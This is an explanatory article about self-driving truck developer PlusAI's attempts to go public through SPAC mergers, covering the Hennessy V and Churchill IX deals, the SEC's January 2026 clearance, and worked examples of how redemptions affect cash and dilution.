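# PlusAI's planned stock-market listing: the SEC clearance of January 2026 and what followed

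## PlusAI and how a merger with a SPAC leads to a listing

PlusAI, a California developer of self-driving software for heavy trucks, spent 2026 trying to list its shares on Nasdaq by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed shell that raises cash and then merges with a private company, which becomes listed through the merger. PlusAI (2026) announced that on January 12 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had declared effective the filing for its merger with Churchill Capital Corp IX (Churchill IX), which had scheduled a shareholder vote for February 3. Churchill IX postponed the vote, and the two companies ended their agreement on April 20. On September 3 PlusAI announced a new merger with Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp (Texas Ventures III), according to SiliconANGLE's *Self-driving truck firm PlusAI takes third run at listing* (2026).

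FreightWaves' *PlusAI clears SEC hurdle for SPAC merger, eyes February debut* (2026) reports that PlusAI's chief executive, David Liu, still expected the shares to be trading in February. The SEC's clearance allowed Churchill IX to hold its shareholder vote and to issue new shares if the merger closed. Shareholders could still withdraw their money, as most usually do in a SPAC merger.

### What PlusAI sells

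Liu founded the company, formally Plus Automation, Inc., in 2016 with Shawn Kerrigan, Hao Zheng and Tim Daly, all of whom still hold senior posts. Its headquarters are in Santa Clara. Truck makers install PlusAI's driving system, SuperDrive, at the factory, an approach that Heavy Duty Trucking's *PlusAI Going Public to Fund Autonomous Truck Launch* (2026) contrasts with retrofitting existing trucks. The partners are Traton (the group behind the International, Scania and MAN brands), Hyundai and Iveco. Fleets would pay a recurring fee to use the software. PlusAI plans to launch the factory-built trucks commercially in 2027. Its revenue so far comes from selling driving data, models and simulation tools from its development platform, HyperFoundry.

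PlusAI describes SuperDrive as a Level 4 system, which means that it does all the driving within defined conditions, such as certain highways, and that no human is expected to take over. The label describes what the finished product is meant to do. On the freight runs that PlusAI's *Transforming Transportation with Physical AI* (2026) presents to investors, a safety driver in the cab still supervises the system and can take control.

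### From a $10 share to a new ticker

A SPAC's sponsor is the group that sets up the shell company and in practice runs it. The sponsor receives founder shares at a nominal price, normally enough to make up 20% of all shares once the SPAC has sold stock to the public. It also puts in some money, usually by buying warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The SPAC spends that money on the costs of its share sale and on the search for a merger partner.

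The SPAC then sells units to investors at $10 each. A unit typically contains one share and either a warrant or a fraction of a warrant. The proceeds go into a trust account and are usually invested in safe, interest-bearing instruments. The SPAC may use them only for a merger, to pay shareholders who redeem their shares, or to pay everyone back if it winds up. Investors don't yet know which company they will own, but when the SPAC proposes a merger, each public shareholder can redeem their shares for a proportional part of the trust account.

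A SPAC has a deadline for completing a merger. The SEC staff's investor bulletin *What You Need to Know About SPACs* gives two years as typical and three as the usual limit for a listed SPAC, though shareholders can often vote for an extension within that limit. If the SPAC misses the deadline, it returns the trust money to the public shareholders and dissolves. The founder shares have no claim on the trust, so the sponsor then loses everything it put in, as DLA Piper (2021) explains.

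If the sponsor finds a company in time, the two sides sign a merger agreement that sets a pre-money equity value, the value they assign to the company's shares before new cash comes in. The agreement conventionally values each SPAC share at $10, so a pre-money value of $400 million gives the company's owners about 40 million shares. The company often insists on a minimum cash condition, an amount of cash that must be available for the merger to close.

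Because the parties don't yet know how much money will remain in the trust after redemptions, they usually seek other funding too, most often through a PIPE (private investment in public equity), in which selected investors commit money alongside the merger. PIPE investors see confidential information before they decide, so a large PIPE at the full $10 can reassure everyone else. It is less reassuring when the sponsor has quietly given the PIPE investors some of its own shares or warrants. Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan (2021) report in *A Sober Look at SPACs* that this does happen.

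The SPAC registers the new shares by filing a Form S-4 with the SEC, which also contains the document that goes to voting shareholders. After a review, the SEC declares the filing effective. This is a formal step and doesn't mean the SEC has judged the deal to be good. The SPAC can then send out the document, hold the vote and collect redemption requests, which have a separate deadline.

If the vote passes and the other conditions are met, the merger closes. Redeeming shareholders get cash, the merged company receives what is left in the trust plus any PIPE money, and the shares start trading under a new name and ticker. Churchill IX's ticker was to change from CCIX to PLS.

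These last steps can take only a few days. Churchill Capital Corp XI, a later shell in the same series, held its vote on a merger with the Oregon company Agility Robotics on November 2, 2026. Turoczy (2026) reported in *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026* that the parties expected to close on November 4 and begin trading as AGLT on November 5. On that timetable, a vote on February 3 could easily have put PlusAI on Nasdaq within the same week.

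### Voting yes and taking the money back

More than 84% of the votes cast favoured the Agility merger, yet holders of about 61.5% of the public shares redeemed them. Unless most of the redeeming holders did not vote, many of them approved a merger they did not want to take part in. The trust supplied about $164 million instead of the planned amount of about $420 million.

Fleming (2022), in *Recommendation of the Investor Advocate*, a memorandum from the SEC official who represents investors' interests, describes how SPAC redemption rules changed. In older SPACs, a shareholder had to vote against the merger to get cash back, and the merger failed if redemptions passed a ceiling, typically between 20% and 40% of the shares. Hedge funds and activist investors apparently found that they could threaten to vote no unless someone paid them off, a practice that Nasdaq called greenmail. After the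 2008 financial crisis, Nasdaq obtained SEC approval for a procedure that let every shareholder redeem, whatever they thought of the deal. SPACs raised their ceilings at the same time, in one 2009 case to 88%, and the New York Stock Exchange dropped its own 40% limit in 2017.

That left the vote and the money as separate decisions, and a fund has good reasons to answer them differently. Take a SPAC whose trust holds $10.40 a share just before the redemption deadline:

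- If the shares trade at $10.38, redeeming pays slightly more than selling. Keeping the shares means swapping a certain $10.40 for a stake in a company whose price nobody guarantees.
- If the shares trade at $12, redeeming would throw away $1.60 a share. A fund that wants to leave will sell on the market, and the buyer's decision then determines whether the cash stays in the trust.

A market price close to the trust value suggests that many shareholders will redeem. It is weaker evidence of what investors think of the target than it seems, because the right to redeem keeps a SPAC's shares at roughly $10 or above before the merger even if investors think poorly of the company. *The SPAC Trap* makes this point central to its criticism. Shareholders who miss the redemption deadline lose this price floor.

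A fund that is redeeming its shares gains nothing by voting against the merger. Redemptions are paid when the merger closes, so if it fails, the fund has to wait for its money, perhaps until the SPAC winds up. The fund also keeps its warrants after redeeming its shares, and those are worth something only if the SPAC completes a merger, good or bad.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller (2023), in *Redeeming SPACs*, call the result empty voting, because the votes no longer carry an economic stake. In their 2010 to 2021 data, shareholders redeemed 54.2% of SPAC shares on average. Klausner and colleagues studied all 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020 and found a median redemption rate of 73%, with a quarter of the SPACs above 95%. These figures understate the turnover, since some holders sell instead of redeeming. In the median SPAC, the large institutions that held shares before the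 merger announcement had disposed of 98% of them by the first filings after closing. Investors who bought at the initial sale and redeemed earned 11.6% a year on average, with practically no risk of loss. In effect, they were paid, mostly in warrants, to lend the shell their cash for a while.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller also found that SPACs with more redemptions performed worse after the merger, even within ten days. They see redemptions as a rough market test of the target, and propose that a merger should fail if investors redeem more than half of the shares. Fleming asked the exchanges for much the same rule, which would have blocked Agility's merger. Their interpretation of redemptions is plausible, but some of the effect is probably mechanical, because redemptions reduce the SPAC's cash but not the number of founder shares.

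### An invented SPAC at three redemption rates

Suppose a hypothetical SPAC has sold 10 million shares at $10 each and holds the $100 million in trust. Its sponsor has 2.5 million founder shares, 20% of the 12.5 million total. The SPAC agrees to merge with a company at a pre-money value of $400 million, so the company's owners will receive 40 million shares. This example excludes interest, fees, warrants and any PIPE.

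| Public shares redeemed | Cash delivered | Sponsor's share of the SPAC before the merger | Sponsor's share of the merged company | Cash per SPAC share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $90 million | 21.7% | 4.9% | $7.83 |
| 50% | $50 million | 33.3% | 5.3% | $6.67 |
| 90% | $10 million | 71.4% | 5.7% | $2.86 |

The cash falls by almost nine-tenths from the top row to the bottom, while the sponsor's share of the merged company rises slightly. The founder stake has a nominal value of $25 million throughout, at the agreed $10 a share, so with 90% redemption the company has in effect given up $25 million of stock to raise $10 million. Fees make this worse, because the banks that handle a SPAC's share sale typically collect 3.5% of the original proceeds when the merger closes, usually with no reduction for redemptions. Here that is $3.5 million, which is about 4% of $90 million but more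 than a third of $10 million.

The shareholders who don't redeem and the target's owners bear the cost of the founder shares. In the middle row, if the target really is worth $400 million, the merged company has $450 million of value spread over 47.5 million shares, or $9.47 each. Shareholders who redeemed got $10 a share, while those who stayed lost 53 cents a share and the target's owners gave up about $21 million.

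The owners can protect themselves by negotiating a headline value above what the company is worth. They break even if its true value is about $267 million, because each share in the merged company is then worth $6.67, the same as the cash behind each SPAC share. Klausner and colleagues found that targets did appear to bargain on the basis of the cash they would receive, which left the shareholders who had not redeemed with most of the cost. The median SPAC in their group had $5.70 in net cash per share at the merger, and by November 2021 the median market-adjusted return for those shareholders was minus 88%. A pre-money value in a SPAC announcement is therefore a negotiated number of shares multiplied by $10, and only loosely an estimate of what the company would sell for.

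A sponsor can gain from a poor merger that leaves public holders worse off than no merger would. If the merged company's shares drop to $4, a public holder who didn't redeem has lost 60%, but the founder shares are still worth $10 million. If there is no merger, the public holders get their $10 a share back with interest and the sponsor gets nothing. Sponsors still prefer good deals, which pay them more, and some cancel part of their founder shares to rescue a merger when redemptions run high. In the 2019–20 group, those concessions generally didn't make up for the cash lost to redemptions.

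A PIPE can fill the gap. In the bottom row, $40 million of new money would bring cash back to $50 million. The minimum cash condition instead protects the target by letting it walk away, though it may not want to. The company that merged with the SPAC Twelve Seas had required $125 million but went ahead with $37 million, since the alternative was not to go public at all.

### How an ordinary public offering differs

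In an initial public offering (IPO) a company sells its own new shares through investment banks, which gauge demand, and the final price is set the day before trading starts. In a SPAC merger the sponsor and the target negotiate the price months ahead, often with PIPE investors also influencing it. Klausner and colleagues think supporters of SPACs overstate the certainty this gives the target. Their example is the equipment company Nesco, which had to accept new terms less than three weeks before closing in 2019, giving up $75 million in cash for shares that soon fell from $10 to $3. The amount of cash is even less certain than the price, because it depends on redemptions that become known only shortly before the merger closes. SPACs have also cost more, with a median cost of 62% of the cash delivered, against 28% for IPOs of the same period. They did have a clear attraction in the use of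 forecasts. Companies rarely publish financial projections in an IPO for fear of lawsuits, but lawyers long believed that a legal safe harbour covered projections in a merger. The SEC's 2024 rules brought the disclosure requirements for the two routes closer together, as Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on SPAC IPOs and De-SPACs* (2024) describes, but investor presentations for SPAC mergers still contain projections. PlusAI's main product was not due to go on sale until 2027, so much of the case for buying its shares had to rest on projections.

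## 2021 to June 2025: a cancelled $3.3 billion deal and the agreement with Churchill

In 2021 PlusAI, then called Plus, was starting to deliver PlusDrive in the United States and China. PlusDrive was a driver-assistance system for long-haul trucks that kept a human driver in the cab. On May 10 the company announced a merger with Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V (Hennessy V), a SPAC that had raised $345 million in January. Han Kun (2021), a law firm that advised one of Plus's investors, expected the shares to trade on the New York Stock Exchange as PLAV and put the merged company's market value at about $3.3 billion.

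### Half a billion dollars and a plan that needed China

Marvin (2020), in *Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V*, a profile of the SPAC with later updates, reports that Plus stood to receive up to about $500 million. This included $345 million from the trust account if nobody redeemed, and $150 million from a PIPE at $10 a share, whose investors included funds managed by BlackRock and the D. E. Shaw group. If every public shareholder had redeemed, Plus would still have received the $150 million, provided the merger closed. Its existing owners expected to hold about 80% of the merged company.

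The business plan covered China and the United States. In China, the truck maker FAW was about to mass-produce a heavy truck, the J7 L3, with PlusDrive already installed. In the United States, Plus fitted its system to existing trucks, and one large private fleet had picked it to supply 1,000 trucks. The company expected to have tens of thousands of supervised trucks on the road within a few years. It expected these trucks to earn money and, by the end of 2024, to have recorded enough driving data for Plus to remove the driver.

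The target was 8 billion miles of real driving, according to FreightWaves' *Plus delivering autonomous systems in China after equipping Amazon trucks in US*. A long-haul truck covers something like 100,000 miles a year, so reaching the target would take about 80,000 truck-years of driving in roughly three years. A few thousand American retrofits could not have produced that much driving, but factory production at FAW's scale perhaps could have. Plus had so far demonstrated driverless trucks only in closed environments, including 20 miles of new highway near Shanghai.

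Plus also had a sales channel in China. It announced in December 2020 that the FAW trucks would go on sale through Full Truck Alliance (FTA), a Chinese company whose app connects truck drivers with people who need goods moved. More than 10 million truckers used the app that year. FTA was also one of Plus's largest shareholders, and its shareholding later mattered more for the listing than anything in the business plan.

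### Regulation "outside of the United States"

Hennessy V announced on September 27, 2021, that it was revising the merger, the first public sign of trouble. SPACInsider's *Hennessy Capital Investment V (HCIC) Revising Plus Deal* (2021) reported that the parties would probably miss the November 8 deadline, after which the agreement allowed a party to withdraw. They ended the agreement on November 8.

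In their joint statement, *Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V and Plus Mutually Agree to Terminate* (2021), Hennessy Capital and Plus cite "recent developments in the regulatory environment outside of the United States". Plus would restructure parts of its business, and the two companies might then discuss a new merger. Neither owed the other a termination fee. They could have agreed to move the November 8 date in their contract. A SPAC that sold its shares in January 2021 would normally have had until January 2023 to complete a merger, so the decision to stop suggests they expected the restructuring to take a long time.

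The statement doesn't name a country. FreightWaves guessed China in *SPAC merger collapses for autonomous trucking software developer Plus*, and Plus more or less confirmed this two years later. According to *Plus splits US, China operations as tensions rise* (2023), a Reuters story in The Star, FTA raised nearly $1.6 billion by listing in New York in June 2021, and about two weeks later China's cyberspace regulator extended an inquiry into risks to national data security to cover FTA. Plus told Reuters that FTA then suggested Plus pause its own listing.

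Two unnamed people told Reuters that FTA disliked the regulatory climate and worried about how its stake in Plus would look to Chinese regulators. Their account has weaker support than the company's own confirmation, but it is plausible because Plus collected data on Chinese roads, partly through FTA, and was about to list in the United States just as Beijing was investigating FTA over data.

Plus also had an unusually strong reason to heed a suggestion from FTA. Pandaily's *Full Truck Alliance May Acquire China Arm of Startup Plus*, citing FTA's 2021 prospectus, reports that FTA held 60.37% of the voting rights in Plus in December 2020, although FTA said it did not control the company's major decisions. Plus raised more money in early 2021, which may have reduced FTA's share of the votes before the merger agreement. Still, Hennessy V could withdraw if Plus failed to obtain a "Transaction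 Consent", presumably the approval of Plus's shareholders, and Plus probably could not have obtained that if FTA objected.

The problem was Plus's ownership and geography, not the SEC or American investors' opinion of the trucks. Plus began to fix it.

### Separating the Chinese business

Plus had raised much of its money from Chinese investors. *满帮收购的自动驾驶名企，谋求第三次SPAC上市* (2026), an article from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, lists Sequoia China, GSR Ventures, Lightspeed China and FTA among the early backers and reports that a funding round in early 2021 raised $420 million. Investors in that round included an arm of the state-owned carmaker SAIC, the private equity firm CPE and the broker Guotai Junan International.

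FTA's exact stake is less clear. According to Pandaily's account of the prospectus, FTA owned 30% of Plus after leading a round in 2018, and later about 25% as other investors came in. Reuters's sources put the stake at more than 30% shortly before the separation. FTA may have bought more shares in between, since Wu's *Full Truck Alliance inherits Plus.ai smart-driving team* lists it as a participant in two later rounds. The prospectus is the better source for 2021.

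At the end of 2022 the Chinese and American teams each had about 200 people, Wu reports, and the plan was for the whole Chinese team to go to FTA. Plus had completed the split by October 2023, a process that a person directly involved compared to "separating conjoined twins". The Chinese company, Zhijia Technology, would develop trucks for China with FTA, and the American company kept the name Plus and the markets outside China. FTA swapped some of its shares in Plus for a larger stake in Zhijia.

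Two of Reuters's sources said that most of Plus's business before the split had come from China. If so, the American company gave up most of its business to solve its regulatory problem. The sources also said FTA was by then the controlling shareholder of Zhijia, which seems premature. Full Truck Alliance (2025) announced in May 2025 that its board had approved a further $125 million investment in Plus PRC Holding, the Chinese business's holding company. Part of that sum was money FTA had already lent the company through convertible notes. FTA expected the investment to bring its stake to at least 52.8% of the equity and 56.2% of the votes, and only then to control the board and include the company in its own accounts. FTA says it later completed the majority purchase and that the Chinese company is now called Giga.AI Technology.

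The shared history still causes confusion. The 金融界 article treats the two companies as one, and its headline describes the firm seeking a third SPAC merger in 2026 as a company that FTA had acquired. That acquisition was FTA's takeover of the Chinese company in July 2025, when FTA's stake reached 80.8%. It did not include PlusAI, the company in Santa Clara. FTA appears to have kept some shares in the American company after the 2023 swap, since Plus described FTA's stake there as reduced, not sold.

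The 2021 plan had called for factory installation in China, FAW's home market, which went to Zhijia in the split. By 2025 PlusAI was working with Iveco, already a partner in 2021, and with Traton and Hyundai, which do not appear in the terms of the Hennessy deal. The company now proposed to bring factory-built trucks to the United States and Europe and to make its Level 4 system, SuperDrive, its main product. It had moved its planned date for driving without a human from the end of 2024 to 2027.

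There is a sensible case for this change, since a truck maker can build the sensors and computers into the vehicle, and one production line can reach far more trucks than a retrofit business. But the change also meant that PlusAI's main income would begin only when the truck makers were ready, and until then it needed outside funding.

### Churchill IX and Michael Klein

The money was to come from Churchill IX, a Cayman Islands shell company. The former investment banker Michael Klein controls it, and its sponsor is an affiliate of his firm, M. Klein and Company. Transport Topics' *PlusAI Scraps Plans for Public Listing a Second Time* (2026) notes that the same investment group took the electric-car maker Lucid Motors public. Klein's group also merged Churchill XI with Agility Robotics in November 2026. Both cases show that the group can complete a merger with a vehicle or robotics company.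 They are less useful for predicting how much cash a merger will raise, because many of Churchill XI's shareholders redeemed their shares.

According to its *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2025), the shell company Churchill Capital Corp IX sold 28.75 million units at $10 each on May 6, 2024, and put the entire $287.5 million into its trust account. Each unit contained one share and a quarter of a warrant, and a whole warrant allows its holder to buy a share for $11.50. The trust held US government securities, and interest had raised its value to $304.5 million, about $10.59 a share, by September 30, 2025. Churchill IX had $178,774 in cash outside the trust. Its management warned of substantial doubt about whether it could continue for another year, mostly because it would have to wind up if it missed its deadline.

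That deadline was originally May 6, 2026, two years after the share sale. Churchill IX's rules added three months if the company had signed at least a letter of intent by then, so the agreement with PlusAI moved the deadline to August 6, 2026.

The sponsor had paid $25,000 for 7,187,500 founder shares, 20% of the founder and public shares together. It had also bought 725,000 units for $7.25 million at the time of the share sale. At $10 each, its shares would be nominally worth about $79 million if a merger closed, but Klein's group stood to lose the roughly $7.3 million it had put in if Churchill IX wound up without one.

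### The terms of June 5, 2025

PlusAI and Churchill IX signed their agreement on June 5, 2025. It gave PlusAI a pre-money equity value of $1.2 billion and would raise up to $300 million in gross proceeds, enough to fund the company through the planned launch of factory-built trucks in 2027, according to Churchill IX's law firm (Willkie, 2025). Shareholders of both companies had to approve the merger, and the parties expected to close in the fourth quarter of 2025. The merged company would use the name PlusAI, and its shares would trade as PLS and its warrants as PLSW.

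The deal was legally structured as two mergers. A subsidiary that Churchill IX had set up for the purpose would merge into PlusAI, making PlusAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Churchill IX. PlusAI would then merge into a second Churchill IX subsidiary. Lawyers often use two steps like this for tax reasons. In practice, PlusAI's owners would exchange their shares for shares in Churchill IX, which was already listed.

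The $300 million was a ceiling because it was the money in the trust account, which PlusAI would receive in full only if no public shareholder redeemed. The trust held about $301 million at the end of June 2025, so the figure did not include a PIPE like the one in the Hennessy deal. At the 73% median redemption rate that Klausner and colleagues found for mergers in 2019 and 2020, the $304.5 million in the trust that September would have shrunk to about $82 million. The banks that had handled Churchill IX's share sale were also due a deferred fee of $10.1 million when a merger closed. If redemptions did not reduce that fee, PlusAI would have been left with about $72 million before other costs. At that redemption rate, the sponsor would have owned slightly more of PlusAI than the remaining public shareholders combined.

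The original agreement gave PlusAI some protection against this through a $100 million minimum cash condition. If only trust money counted, redemptions of about two-thirds would have left the condition unmet, and the median redemption rate is higher than that. The sponsor had also agreed to a small earnout, under which it would keep 1,078,125 of its founder shares, or 15% of them, only if certain conditions were met later.

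On September 18, 2025, Churchill Capital Corp IX and PlusAI amended the merger agreement to remove the $100 million condition, so it no longer guaranteed PlusAI a minimum amount of cash. The sponsor's own agreement changed the same day so that its shares no longer had to vest. The quarterly report gives no reason for either change. Both appeared to favour the sponsor, though PlusAI may have preferred a listing with little cash to no listing, as the company that merged with Twelve Seas did.

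### From $3.3 billion to $1.2 billion

Transport Topics compares valuations of $3.3 billion in the 2021 deal and $1.2 billion in the 2025 deal, but these measure different things, so the 64% difference doesn't measure a fall in PlusAI's value. Han Kun's wording shows that the $3.3 billion was the expected market value of the whole merged company, including the new cash and the shares of Hennessy V's investors, although Euronews (2021) described it as the value of the startup. The $1.2 billion was for PlusAI alone, before any cash came in.

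Both deals can be valued on the same basis. Under the 2021 deal, PlusAI's owners were to hold about 80% of a $3.3 billion company, a stake worth about $2.64 billion. For 2025, a value of $1.2 billion at $10 a share gives PlusAI's owners 120 million shares. Adding Churchill IX's public shares and the sponsor's shares brings the total to about 156.7 million, or $1.57 billion, if nobody redeems. Marvin puts enterprise value, which is roughly a company's market value plus its debts and minus its cash, at $2.473 billion for 2021. SPACInsider's *Churchill Capital Corp. IX (CCIX) to Combine with Plus in $1.3Bn Deal* puts it at $1.308 billion for 2025.

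| Measure | 2021, Hennessy V | 2025, Churchill IX | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares of the existing owners (PlusAI alone) | about $2.64 billion (calculated) | $1.2 billion | 55% |
| Market value of the merged company | about $3.3 billion | about $1.57 billion (calculated) | 53% |
| Enterprise value of the merged company | $2.473 billion | $1.308 billion | 47% |

So the price roughly halved. The calculated figure for 2021 also fits with private investors' valuation at the time. The 金融界 article puts the company's value after the early 2021 funding round at 16.4 billion yuan, then about $2.5 billion.

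Part of the fall reflects the split, because the 2021 company included the Chinese business and the 2025 company did not. FTA's takeover allows a rough correction for this. On the 金融界 figures, FTA's 80.8% of the Chinese company was worth about 1.38 billion yuan in July 2025, which implies roughly $235 million for the whole. Adding this to PlusAI's $1.2 billion gives a little over $1.4 billion, still about 46% below the 2021 figure. The correction ignores money that both companies raised or spent in the meantime, but it suggests that losing China explains only a modest part of the decline, and that most of it came from investors and sponsors placing a lower value on self-driving trucks, or on this company's chances with them.

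The lower price also had less outside support. In 2021 the PIPE investors had committed $150 million at $10 a share, with no right to redeem. In 2025 PlusAI agreed the price with a sponsor that needed a merger, and Churchill IX's public shareholders could decide later whether to redeem their shares or stay invested at that price.

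## June 2025 to January 2026: the SEC review and what it cleared

The parties had planned to close the merger in the last quarter of 2025 but missed that target. After signing the agreement, the companies took 106 days to file a Form S-4, and the SEC took another 115 days to declare it effective.

### Four versions in four months

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews these filings. Its lawyers and accountants send the companies a letter of numbered comments, typically after about four weeks. They might ask what assumptions a revenue forecast is based on, or how the SPAC's board arrived at a valuation. The companies answer each point in a letter and file an amended S-4, which can prompt further comments. Once the staff have no more questions, the companies ask the SEC to declare the filing effective at a particular date and time.

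By default, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing. Companies nearly always include a clause that delays this until the SEC acts, because the SEC can stop an offering if it finds the document deficient.

MarketBeat's *Churchill Capital Corp IX/Cayman (CCIXU) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) dates the first public version of the PlusAI filing, number 333-290370, to the evening of September 18, 2025. Churchill Capital Corp IX's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), gives September 19, presumably because the SEC gives evening filings the next business day's date. The companies filed amendments on December 5, December 30 and January 12.

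The first amendment took eleven weeks. Much of the federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12, and the SEC's staff reviewed almost no filings in that period, which probably caused most of the delay. The next two amendments took 25 and 13 days. When the companies announced the December 30 version, they expected to close the merger in the first quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga's *PlusAI Files Amended SEC Registration Statement For SPAC Merger With Churchill IX* (2025).

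The companies filed the last amendment early on the morning of January 12 and the final prospectus that afternoon. The SEC staff had almost certainly finished asking questions by then, and the last amendment probably only filled in details. The companies filed three amendments, so there were probably at least two rounds of comments. The SEC publishes its comment letters and the companies' replies at least 20 business days after a review ends. MarketBeat's list contains none for this filing, but it may leave out that type of document.

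The SEC declared PlusAI's filing effective on January 12, according to the company's January 13 announcement, its annual report and the list of filings. FreightWaves incorrectly put the clearance in late January.

During the review, on December 19, Churchill IX held the annual general meeting that Nasdaq requires of listed companies. SPACs often call shareholder meetings to ask for more time to complete a merger, and shareholders can then redeem their shares months before any merger vote. Churchill IX's deadline stayed at August 6, 2026, and it had 29,475,000 Class A shares on both November 12 and February 5, so nobody redeemed. The trust account was therefore intact when the SEC cleared the S-4. It held about $308 million at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Churchill Capital Corp IX/Cayman*, or about $10.70 for each public share.

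### Disclosure, not merit

The SEC's staff check whether a filing appears to give investors the information they need, not whether PlusAI is worth $1.2 billion or whether its software can drive a truck. Congress chose this approach in the Securities Act of 1933. It allows a company to sell shares in a very bad business if the company describes the business accurately. Some US states went further and judged offerings on their merits. In 1980, for example, Massachusetts regulators stopped individuals in the state from buying Apple's first public shares because they thought the price was too high.

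The Act also makes it illegal to tell a buyer that effectiveness means the SEC has approved a security or found the document accurate. The companies' January 13 announcement includes the usual disclaimer, "nor has any authority passed upon or endorsed the merits of the offering". SEC staff can challenge a statement that looks incomplete or inconsistent, but they do not audit the company. The companies and the people who sign the filing remain responsible for its accuracy, as do the auditors for the annual accounts.

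In the same announcement, PlusAI listed its recent progress in testing SuperDrive, so a hurried reader could easily have taken the SEC's decision as a judgment on the trucks. SEC staff may ask a company to define a test measure or explain what a launch date depends on, but they don't inspect vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicle safety, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates trucking companies, and the states largely decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads. An effective S-4 does not count as approval from any of these regulators.

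A prospectus goes out of date, so after Churchill IX postponed its vote into the spring, the companies filed an updated version on March 31. The SEC declared it effective on April 2, the second time it had cleared the document. The companies ended the merger agreement on April 20 because of market conditions and filed to withdraw the registration on April 22, according to Churchill Capital Corp IX's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Churchill IX had issued no shares under the registration.

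### What the 2024 rules added

The SEC adopted new rules for SPACs in January 2024, and most took effect that July. They applied to the whole Churchill deal. PlusAI's earlier planned merger with Hennessy V would have closed under looser rules.

A company that merges with a SPAC must now register the shares jointly with it, which makes both legally responsible for the filing. MarketBeat lists Plus Automation, Inc. alongside Churchill IX on the first S-4 and all three amendments. PlusAI's senior executives and a majority of its directors therefore had to sign. If such a filing contains a serious misstatement, investors who received shares under it can sue the companies and the signatories without proving that anyone lied. The individuals can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but that defense isn't available to the companies.

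This gives the target's managers a good reason to check the document. It works less well as compensation for investors, because money that the merged company pays its shareholders comes out of a business they already own. Claims against executives and their insurers avoid that problem. All of this depends on the merger closing, because investors have no claim over shares they never received.

The rules also make projections riskier to publish, because they exclude SPAC mergers from the legal safe harbour that a 1995 law created for projections by listed companies that give adequate warnings. A company that publishes projections must now explain the main assumptions and disclose whether the projections still reflect management's view. This mattered for PlusAI because its case to investors rested largely on projections.

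Courts still take warnings into account even without the 1995 protection. The companies' announcement lists many, including PlusAI's history of losses and the possibility that it would never commercialize its technology. The companies also warned that redemptions could leave the merged company "with insufficient cash to execute its business plans".

Two further requirements concern what a SPAC costs its own shareholders. The prospectus must show how much value would back each share at several plausible redemption levels. For each level, it must also give the valuation of the merged company at which each unredeemed share would be worth at least the SPAC's IPO price, here $10. Klausner and colleagues had calculated something similar for older SPACs, whose shareholders generally had to work it out themselves.

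The prospectus must also describe the sponsor's pay and conflicts of interest, and the board's reasons for accepting the merger. The SEC had proposed requiring SPACs to state whether they believed a deal was fair to outside shareholders, but it dropped this from the final rules. A board can comply by explaining how it reached its decision, even if the explanation is unconvincing.

Shareholders must normally receive the document, which runs to roughly 800 pages, at least 20 calendar days before they vote. Churchill IX's meeting on February 3 was 22 days after the SEC's decision, almost the earliest date the companies could have chosen.

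### How many shares PlusAI's owners would get

The merger agreement set an exchange ratio, the number of new shares that each existing PlusAI share would become:

exchange ratio = (equity value ÷ number of PlusAI shares) ÷ $10

The equity value was $1.2 billion plus the net proceeds of any genuine share sale by PlusAI before the merger closed. The number of PlusAI shares included preferred stock, converted into common shares, and shares due under vested options and other awards. If that number had been 240 million, for example, each PlusAI share would have become half a share in the merged company. The total would be 120 million new shares regardless of the number of PlusAI shares.

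That total is inexact because it included shares reserved for people who had not yet exercised their vested options, and excluded unvested options and stock awards. If PlusAI had raised $50 million from private investors before closing, its shareholders would have received another 5 million shares, also valued at $10 each.

The agreement also included an earnout of up to 15 million more shares for PlusAI's owners, in three blocks of 5 million. The merged company would issue each block if, during the first five years, its average share price reached a target on 15 trading days within a 180-day period. Issuing all three blocks would have diluted other shareholders by roughly a tenth.

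Churchill IX was to move its legal home from the Cayman Islands to Delaware, rename itself PlusAI Holdings, Inc. and issue two classes of stock. Class A shares would carry one vote each and Class B shares a quarter of a vote. Class B shares were for PlusAI holders whose existing shares already had that restriction, which Churchill IX attributes to "regulatory purposes". An amendment of September 8, 2025, clarified that employees who exercised options under one PlusAI plan would also get Class B shares. I can't name these holders with confidence, but PlusAI's remaining Chinese investors are an obvious possibility, since reduced votes would limit their influence without forcing them to sell.

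PlusAI's owners also couldn't sell their shares immediately. Half could be sold after 180 days, or earlier if the average price reached $12 on 15 trading days. The other half could be sold after 360 days, or earlier if the price reached $14. In the first months, most of the shares available to trade would therefore have come from Churchill IX's public shareholders, and every redemption would have reduced that supply.

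### If half the public shares were redeemed

The table applies these terms to Churchill IX's position at the end of 2025. It assumes 120 million shares for PlusAI's owners, 7,912,500 for the sponsor and a redemption price of $10.70. The cash column deducts the $10.1 million that Churchill IX owed the banks from its original share sale. The table excludes warrants, the earnout, unvested awards and other deal costs.

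| Public shares redeemed | Cash after the bank fee | PlusAI's owners | Public shareholders | Sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $297.6 million | 76.6% | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| 50% | $143.8 million | 84.3% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| 75% | $66.8 million | 88.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 90% | $20.7 million | 91.8% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

In the 50% row, holders of 14.375 million shares redeem and receive $153.8 million, which leaves the same amount in the trust. The banks' fee reduces this to $143.8 million, and the merged company has about 142.3 million shares. If PlusAI is worth the agreed $1.2 billion, the merged company is worth $1.344 billion, or $9.44 a share. Someone who kept their shares has given up $10.70 in cash for each share, a loss of about 12%.

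For each share to be worth $10, the merged company would have to be worth $1.423 billion, or about $1.28 billion for PlusAI without the cash. But by January a shareholder could redeem each share for $10.70. To match that, PlusAI would have to be worth about $1.38 billion, 15% more than the price the two companies had agreed.

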